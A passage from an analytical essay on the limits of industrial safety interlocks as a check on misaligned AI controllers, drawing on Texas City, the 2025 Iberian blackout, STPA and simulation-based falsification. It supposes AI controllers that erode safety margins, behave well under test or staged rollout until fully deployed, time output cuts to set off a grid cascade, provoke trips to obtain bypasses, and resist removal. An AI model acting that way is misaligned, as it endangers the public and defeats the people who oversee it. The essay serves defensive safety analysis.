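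The same thing can happen without an attacker. *A Tale of Two Out of Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) examines two occasions when a Canadian hydroelectric generator was connected to the grid half a cycle out of step. It explains that the protection commonly fitted to generators is not designed to detect this. The resulting current can exceed that of a short circuit at the generator's terminals, the fault that design standards require the machine to withstand.

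Zeller describes several inexpensive remedies, including a second relay with no outside connections that supervises the first. His employer, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, sells protective relays, as does GE, but the second relay follows the same principle as the separate relay trip on the gas vessel. Owners could add it after someone had identified the dangerous state.

### The level instrument at Texas City

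On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. The instructions called for sending liquid on to storage during the start-up, but an operator had closed the outlet valve, and the tower filled for more than three hours.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that the liquid in the tower was 48 metres deep shortly before the explosion. The control room display showed 2.4 metres, or 78% of the level transmitter's range, so the range ended at about 3 metres, roughly 6% of the tower's height. The display also showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. This happened because, once liquid covers this kind of instrument, the reading depends on the liquid's density, and the liquid became less dense as it warmed.

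A working transmitter with the same range could have shown that the level was at least 3 metres, but it would have given the same reading at 4 metres as at 48. The tower had no automatic device to stop it from overfilling. One of the operator's screens showed the flow of liquid out of the unit but not the flow in, so it did not show that the two were badly out of balance.

Liquid eventually spilled into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down the outside. Its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, and they opened for six minutes. The valves discharged into a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The drum was too small, and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the drum.

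The accident is not a pure example of an uncovered state, because several pieces of equipment were also broken that day. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and staff had already reported faults in the level transmitter and in the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye. CSB also blamed cost-cutting, poor training and fatigue among operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

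But the missing protection left the tower at risk even when the alarm worked. Most earlier start-ups had produced high liquid levels in the tower, and the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, none of which the refinery's owners had investigated. A plant can therefore enter a dangerous state repeatedly and still have no interlock that covers it. No interlock would have stopped an AI controller that kept filling the tower with the outlet shut, either.

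### How often the specification is at fault

A specification sets out what a control or safety system must do. If it leaves out a dangerous state, the finished equipment can pass every test and still not protect against that state.

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is the usual source for how often this happens. It keeps the first edition's 1995 analysis of incidents involving control systems. Two press reports, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* and *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, give the same breakdown of 34 incidents by primary cause. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and add up to 34.

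| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification and design together account for 59%, which matches the reports' statement that about three-fifths of the failures were built in before operation began. Better components would not have corrected an inadequate specification. Seven incidents followed changes, which can make a sound specification out of date. At one plant in the IChemE document, a team repeated the review of the relief system a year after start-up and found twelve assumptions that were no longer true. The start-up team had known about this danger and tried to check each modification as it was made.

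The 44% is a rough estimate. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, which they were not, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The incidents are also at least three decades old. HSE maintained in 2003 that the lessons still applied despite advances in technology, which is reasonable, since newer equipment does not stop a hazard analysis team from overlooking a hazard. A specification can also be inadequate because a requirement is wrong rather than missing, so not all 15 incidents were gaps in coverage.

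### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues that safety engineering concentrates too much on components that fail. An accident can also happen when every component works as specified but the components interact in a way nobody intended. Her well-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its leg sensors and software each behaved as designed. But when the legs unfolded, the sensors probably produced a brief signal that the software mistook for touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

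*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a similar problem, called "bursting", in earlier decades' adaptive controllers, which adjusted themselves as they ran. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate and then settle again. During the smooth period, the measurements varied too little for the controller to keep its model of the plant accurate. The oscillation supplied the missing information and the controller corrected itself, so an inspection afterward would find no broken part.

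Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out its four steps:

1. The analysts decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context.
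4. They work out scenarios that could cause those actions or otherwise produce the hazard.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the controller that moves the gas vessel's control valve.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Does the 14-bar trip act? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | It leaves the valve open when the outlet becomes blocked | Yes |
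| Giving it creates the hazard | It raises the pressure to 10 bar when the metal is at −40°C | No |
| The timing or order is wrong | It lets gas in before technicians have removed the air | No |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | It cuts short a slow warming flow, so the metal is still cold when the pressure rises | No |

A good team might find all four with a conventional HAZOP. STPA has the advantage of starting from the commands, so analysts can ask whether a command would be dangerous without first imagining a broken part. The table also stays the same whatever the controller's motives, since a misaligned controller only adds another cause in the fourth step. However, STPA does not estimate how often an unsafe command will occur, and it can miss an interaction that the analysts left out of their control diagram.

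### An optimiser that obeys every limit

An exploiting controller could erode protection without breaking a rule. In *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, Ian Sutton, who writes about process safety, imagines an AI that maximises throughput in a refinery's crude oil unit. Its designers forbid it to exceed equipment limits such as furnace temperature. It learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1% or 2%, and it stays there. Sutton calls the result "obedient but unsafe", because a sticking valve or a small drift in an instrument can then push the unit out of control.

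The margin can disappear quickly. Suppose the furnace's hourly peak temperature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 5°C. If the peaks are normally distributed and independent from hour to hour, the expected number of demands on the trip depends on how far below the trip temperature the optimiser keeps the average peak.

| Average hourly peak, below the trip | Demands per year | One demand in |
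|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| 20°C | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| 15°C | 12 | 1 month |

Moving 10°C closer therefore turns an event that nobody would expect in the plant's lifetime into a monthly one. Real plants have occasional large upsets that a normal distribution does not capture, so the first figure understates the risk, but the steep increase is realistic.

Sutton's example is hypothetical, but he observes that many existing optimisers already tend this way. Alhazmi's experiments contain a mild case. The conventional controller, tuned for the simulated plant's economics, let the reactor pressure peak at 27.97 bar on average, slightly closer to the interlock than Claude Sonnet 5's average of 27.74 bar. The language model kept the larger margin but fed about 19% less of a reactant. An owner who considered that too cautious could reward the model for production, which would encourage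 it to use up the margin.

If each limit has its own trip, an optimiser of this kind mostly tests premise 1, because the trips still act and the danger comes from how often they have to act. It also becomes a problem for premise 4 when it runs close to several limits at once, because the analysts may have judged each limit safe while assuming that everything else was normal. To counter this, owners can give the optimiser its own limits well inside the trip setpoints and measure how much time it spends near them.

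### Assuming a hostile controller

Supporters of the interlock argument can reply that engineers can close all of these gaps. A level trip would have stopped the filling at Texas City, and engineers know how to count pressure swings. But they have to find the gaps first, and one way to do that is to assume during the hazard analysis that the controller is hostile.

The Security PHA Review makes this assumption, but it considers only the accidents that an earlier study has listed. A hazard analysis team can go further by asking which combination of commands would do the most harm, including combinations too unlikely to consider as separate faults. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies HAZOP to this kind of threat in the system that controls a dam's spillway gates, including its sensors, commands and operator screens. It combines HAZOP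 with bow-tie analysis, which sets out an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

A hostile-controller analysis is still limited by what the analysts can imagine. Simulation can help because a computer can try far more command sequences than a team could discuss.

### Searching for uncovered states by simulation

Engineers call one form of this search falsification. They write a safety rule, connect it to a simulated plant and look for commands that break it. The search needs to know when it is getting closer, so it gives each simulated run a score called robustness, which *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes as a measure of how closely the run satisfies the rule. For the cold vessel, a suitable score would be:

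robustness = lowest value during the run of (safe pressure at the current temperature − actual pressure)

A run that never comes within 3 bar of the safe pressure limit scores 3 or more. If the pressure peaks half a bar above the limit, the score is −0.5, and the search has found a violation. Otherwise, the search changes the commands to try to lower the score. The formula includes the combination of temperature and pressure that the two separate trips ignore, so the search could find a dangerous state that neither trip covers.

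Such searches usually rely on informed trial and error. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the score does not vary smoothly with the commands, and that a search can settle on a sequence that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall. To keep the problem manageable, engineers often restrict the commands, for example to straight lines between values at evenly spaced times. Even then, a plant with 12 valves that can each be open or shut at ten different times has about 10³⁶ possible sequences.

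A search can therefore miss a violation that exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used test rules that a standard search broke in 55% to 90% of its runs, so the remaining runs on each rule missed a violation that others found. Repeating the search solves the problem when runs succeed this often, because ten independent runs with a 55% success rate would all fail only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if only one run in 1,000 would find a violation, 100 runs would still miss it about 90% of the time.

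Deliberately searching for failures works better than adding random noise. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues in which deliberately chosen disturbances exposed failures of a learned system that were otherwise extremely unlikely to appear. A planning controller would also choose its actions deliberately, so random tests are weak evidence of which failures it could find.

Simulators can also reveal unexpected side effects elsewhere in a plant. For example, opening a valve to refill one tank can empty another. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an AI agent's response to a fault may not suit the plant's current state and may lead to undesirable behaviour. Their simulated plant includes a reactor, distillation equipment, 22 alarms and five sets of duty and standby pumps, so a test can show effects far from the original fault.

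*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents the most relevant recent results for learned controllers. It examines whether an owner can decide from simulations that a trained controller is safe enough to use. The method concentrates its simulations near the boundary between acceptable and failing behaviour, and gives extra weight to conditions that the plant is likely to meet. It then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case a conventional controller takes over.

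Jang and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a simulated paper mill. About 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of the controllers and needed 152 simulated runs, compared with 400 for a grid or random search. This is a useful improvement, but an owner would hardly accept one unsafe approval in 23 without separate interlocks.

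The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee that the chance of approving an unsafe controller, meaning one that fails in more than 5% of the specified conditions, is at most 10%. Those conditions include noisy sensors, delays, drift and sticking valves, but not a controller that is trying to cause harm. The guarantee also assumes that the new controller comes from the same population as the ones used for calibration, which might not be true of a misaligned controller. A planning controller that recognised the simulator could also behave well until it reached the real plant.

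For premise 4, searching over every command the equipment can carry out is therefore better than watching what one controller chooses to do. The results then apply to any controller, including one that behaves differently when tested. An owner can add a safeguard for each dangerous state the search finds, and repeat the search after every change to the plant.

Neither approach can find a hazard that the simulator or the safety rules leave out. In the simulated paper mill, the rules treated as safety constraints covered the weight and moisture of the paper, so a run could satisfy them all while injuring a worker. Alhazmi's checking program predicted the effects of an action six hours ahead, but its model had no information about the disturbance affecting the plant. Jang and colleagues' runs lasted 48 hours for the Tennessee Eastman process and eight hours for the paper mill, too short to reveal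 fatigue that takes 14 months to crack a weld.

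## When shutting down is itself the harm, and harm beyond one site

Even if hazard analysts found every dangerous state and gave each one a working trip, a misaligned controller could still hurt people who depend on the plant by triggering a shutdown. Premise 5 of the interlock argument rules this out by assuming that the safe state is harmless and that harm can't spread beyond the plant.

The first assumption is usually reasonable for the gas vessel and for most process plants, because the hazard to people comes from their contents, which usually become less dangerous once the feed and heating stop.

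Other systems are dangerous to stop because people need what they supply. If a water company's pumps stop, fire hydrants run dry and dirty groundwater can seep into the mains through leaks. A power cut stops trains and traffic lights, and eventually the water pumps too. An aircraft in flight needs its engines and controls until it lands. A protection system can safely disconnect one generator or shut down one engine only if the rest of the system can keep working without it.

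A process plant can also belong in this second group. If the gas vessel supplies a hospital's heating in January, the trip still protects the vessel, but it leaves the hospital without heat.

A controller that can trigger trips can therefore cause outages without defeating any protection. On the vessel, it only has to raise the pressure to 14 bar to cause a trip. Making the trip more reliable doesn't prevent the outage, because it only makes the shutdown more certain.

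Each stop also leads to a restart, which carries its own risk. The accidents at Texas City and Bayer CropScience both began during start-ups. Start-ups also need bypasses, such as the one on the vessel's low-pressure trip, so a controller that provokes a shutdown can bring about a legitimate bypass without asking for permission. The owner can counter this by requiring people to find the cause of any unexplained trip and then run the restart themselves, but this keeps the plant out of production for longer.

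### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in a blackout that did not involve AI. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributed the collapse to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generators disconnecting. The blackout is relevant here because protective devices caused much of the disconnection.

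The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that alternating current moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power, such as a long line carrying little current, raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed or supplied reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In an example from *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), plants absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 take in about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each MW of output. If they reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rises.

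Voltage was already a problem before the final minute. In the preceding half hour, power had twice begun to oscillate across the European grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. In the table below, the three large disconnections come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and most of the other events from Power Magazine.

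| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
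| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects | |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, which held the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants and their protection disconnected them too, so each disconnection made the next more likely. The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW, equivalent to only about 6% of the demand that lost supply, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

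### Protection settings and load shedding

An overvoltage relay protects the equipment behind it. For a solar farm's owner, disconnecting is the safe response to high voltage, just as closing the feed is for the gas vessel. But the grid needed the farm to stay connected and keep absorbing reactive power.

Some of the protection also disconnected plants too early. Elsewhere in Europe, a 400 kV grid normally runs between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left little or no margin. Power Magazine reports that some owners had set their relays below these limits, and that some relays tripped without the delay that would have kept plants connected through a brief spike.

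It also mattered where the relays measured the voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that some thresholds applied at a point away from the plant's connection to the grid. Near Granada, the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, within the stricter European range, but the relay that acted was on the transformer's 220 kV side, according to Enlit. A grid operator watching only the transmission voltage could not have known how close that relay was to acting.

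Modern Power Systems gives 435.4 kV for the first Badajoz disconnection, although the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a section of the panel's report, reports that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's system for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the grid collapsed before its voltage counted as one.

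Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, asked for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent more incorrect disconnections. It is an interested party, and responsibility for the blackout is still in dispute. *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator, the CNMC, said its cases against companies did not in themselves attribute the blackout to those companies. By December 2026 the CNMC had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements, according to *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (El Español, 2026).

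The panel found that the grid's last automatic defence, load shedding, met its requirements in both countries. When generation is lost, the frequency falls, and load shedding disconnects some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. But its designers had planned for a shortage of power, and this collapse began with excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less current. In the panel's simulations, extra rotating machinery to steady the frequency would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe, but larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

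Albustami and Taha report that manual control was also too slow for the final 38 seconds. At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand.

### How a controller could use the same weakness

An AI controller that ran many solar farms could cut their output by 500 MW in less than a minute without triggering the interlocks at the farms. The cut would not look unusual. Enlit reports that the panel described solar plants rapidly cutting their output after electricity prices turned negative, and warned that such sudden changes stress the grid.

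The same reduction would probably do little on a day when the grid had ample voltage control, so a controller planning this would have to choose when to act. It could monitor the voltage at its own farms and wait for a high reading. It would also need some idea of how other plants' relays were set, which is harder to find out.

Restoring a grid is slow and can fail. Engineers have to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, or with lines from a neighbouring country, and then reconnect generation and demand in small matching steps. After the Iberian blackout, attempts to restart from local power stations failed in Galicia, Andalucía and several other areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal took up to 12 hours to restore supply and parts of Spain up to 16. Telephone systems at power stations and local network companies also failed, so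 the people restoring power had trouble reaching one another.

*Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC later warned that Spain's restoration process had never been fully tested. This is the proof-test problem on a national scale, since a complete test would require a blackout. The expert panel recommended realistic tests of individual power stations at least every three years, which would find many faults but not all those that appear when the whole system has to restart together.

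### One model at a hundred plants

The Iberian plants had no common controller, but many responded to events in the same way because they ran in the same mode. A shared AI model could produce much closer coordination.

Suppose one model runs 100 plants like the one with the gas vessel, and it fully opens all 100 control valves at the same moment. Each trip has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0088. If the trips fail independently, the chance that at least one of them fails is:

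1 − (1 − 0.0088)¹⁰⁰ = 0.59

Now add a relief valve at each plant with a PFD of 0.01, close to what the Norwegian offshore tests suggest. A vessel goes over pressure only if its trip and its relief valve both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.0088 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 0.009

The relief valves reduce the chance of at least one overpressure from 59% to 0.9%, which is good evidence for independent layers. With the more cautious relief valve PFD of 0.1 from Lundteigen's tank example, it would be 8.4%. But in every case, about 99 of the 100 plants stop at the same time because their trips work.

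Risk targets for individual sites don't show how many plants are down together. Suppose each plant has one demand a year. With the trip and the relief valve, each plant then has an overpressure about once in 11,400 years on average, which meets a target of once in 10,000 years. That average is the same whether the 100 plants have their demands on different days or all at once, so every site meets its target in both cases.

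The difference is large. Suppose that each trip stops a plant for three days.

| | Demands at random times | All demands at once |
|---|---|---|
| Days of production lost, all plants together | About 300 a year | About 300 a year |
| Plants stopped at a typical moment | None or one | None |
| Time with five or more plants stopped | About 13 hours a year | 3 days a year |
| Most plants likely to stop together | A handful | About 99 |

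If customers have enough gas in storage to replace five missing plants, random trips will rarely leave them short. But they will run short if all 100 plants trip at once, even though yearly production is the same. A hazard analysis for one plant doesn't cover this outcome, because the other 99 are covered by other studies and may belong to other companies.

Accidents can also coincide. Without relief valves, there is a 22% chance that two or more of the 100 trips fail in the same event. The affected plants may then need the same specialist firefighters or spare parts.

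### Making the plants less alike

Supporters of the interlock argument can reply that one model need not run all 100 plants. Owners could divide them among four different controllers. Suppose each controller has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned in a way that stops all its plants.

| | One controller | Four controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some plants stop | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance that all 100 stop | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
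| Average number of plants stopped | 1 | 1 |

Four controllers make some trouble more likely but a complete outage extremely unlikely. This is a good trade if customers can cope with losing 25 plants but not all 100. However, the figure of one in 100 million is far too optimistic for real products, because four suppliers may have adapted the same underlying model or used similar training data, and then one flaw can affect all four. Buyers would have to ask what each product is built on, much as they would ask whether two safety systems share a processor.

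Owners can also stagger a new model or update, for example by running it at five plants for three months before extending it to the rest. This works well against a faulty controller, whose mistakes should start to appear at the first five plants, and fairly well against an exploiting one. But a planning controller could behave well until the update had reached all 100 plants.

A limit on simultaneous changes doesn't depend on noticing bad behaviour first. The expert panel recommended that connection rules or controller settings smooth out rapid changes in power. This constrains a misaligned controller only if the limit is in equipment that the controller can't adjust. Even then, a controller allowed to reduce a plant's output by only 1% a minute can still provoke a trip, which removes all of the output at once.

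Operators of the wider network therefore have to prepare for suddenly losing everything one model controls. Grid operators already check whether the system could survive the loss of any single large component, such as a power station or a line. They could treat all the plants under one model as a single component. If the 100 plants were 50 MW power stations, that component would be 5,000 MW, about two and a half times the three large Iberian disconnections combined. They could then hold more reserves or limit how many plants may use the same model.

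Albustami and Taha's method could help with such a check. For each possible next event, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay, predicts which plants would disconnect, and searches for a fast correction. They designed it for events such as one plant tripping or a line being switched, but an operator could add "every farm run by this model cuts its output" to the list. In simulations that included a network with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection within the seconds it examined. Operators often lack the relay settings it needs for some plants, and it then returns an inconclusive result for those plants.

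Better voltage control would reduce the damage from any cause, including a misaligned controller. It doesn't always require new equipment. EPRI (2025) points out that Spanish rules required renewable plants to be able to control voltage many years before anyone used the capability.

Finally, owners can keep the ability to run without the AI, as the plant at Yokkaichi does. One plant can switch back quickly if its operators still have the skills, but 100 plants that stop together may all need experienced people at once. If a company has ten crews who can restart a plant by hand and each restart takes two days, the last of the 100 plants comes back after 20 days. A yearly exercise in which each plant runs for a week without its AI would keep the skills current and reveal anything that now depends on the model, such as maintenance schedules or the telephone list.

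### Harm that does not pass through the plant

These measures all concern what the controller does with valves and generators. An AI agent at a plant may also have an email account, a connection to the company's network and authority to order supplies. The vessel's trip does not stop a fraudulent invoice, a message telling a contractor to ignore a leak, or unauthorised access to another company's computers of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

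Interlocks thus limit what a plant can do, and they limit an AI system only as far as it acts through that plant. A small neural network that reads six measurements and moves two valves acts almost entirely through the plant. A general-purpose agent that also manages purchasing can act outside the plant, which may be the best protected part of its environment.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provide a scale for comparing harm at a plant with larger harms. They reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They sort such events into three categories:

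- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps costly to contain, but people can contain it.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

The threshold between the first two categories is about $1.4 billion, adjusted for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of what counts as a national-level event. Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight are bounded, four are strict, and none falls below the threshold.

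The $100 million rupture of the gas vessel would count as a deviation, and it would take 14 such ruptures to reach the threshold. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, as much as 300 ruptures. By this measure, most of the harms researchers fear from a loss of control are far larger than an accident at one ordinary plant. Many also have nothing to do with plants, since the scenarios include engineered pandemics, war and economic disruption, and only two concern critical infrastructure.

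The scale fits industrial accidents imperfectly because it measures harm in money. Bhopal killed thousands of people from a single site, which is too severe to call a deviation. The same US assessment also used a much lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so by that standard one ruptured vessel is close to a national-level event. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact. They also use one cost estimate for both the severity of an event and the difficulty of stopping it, although a plant can explode in a second and do no more harm afterwards.

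If an AI had caused a blackout like the Iberian one, the harm would be closer to the bounded category. The oil companies Repsol and Moeve said they would claim 175 million and 50 million euros, and tens of thousands of insured customers also had losses. Stopping 100 plants at once could cause losses on a similar scale without breaking any equipment.

In the interlock argument, engineers call harm "bounded" when equipment limits it in advance. In the taxonomy, the word means only that people eventually bring the event under control, after damage that may run to trillions of dollars. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People finally take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. None of this would change even if every safety trip at every plant worked throughout.

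For harm of this kind, Stix and colleagues recommend controlling what an AI system can reach and what it is allowed to do. Organisations should grant only the access and permissions the task requires, and examine how a failure could spread to connected systems. The controller on the gas vessel needs measurements and a way to move the valve, but not an email account or a company credit card. An agent that orders spare parts needs a way to buy them, but a purchasing system outside its control can hold it to a list of approved suppliers and a monthly spending limit.

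Stix and colleagues expect pressure to loosen these restrictions, because they make AI systems less useful and a more capable system might persuade people to lift them. A plant's owner is similarly tempted to bypass interlocks, but has decades of accident reports showing what can follow. People have much less experience with AI agents that can spend money and send messages.
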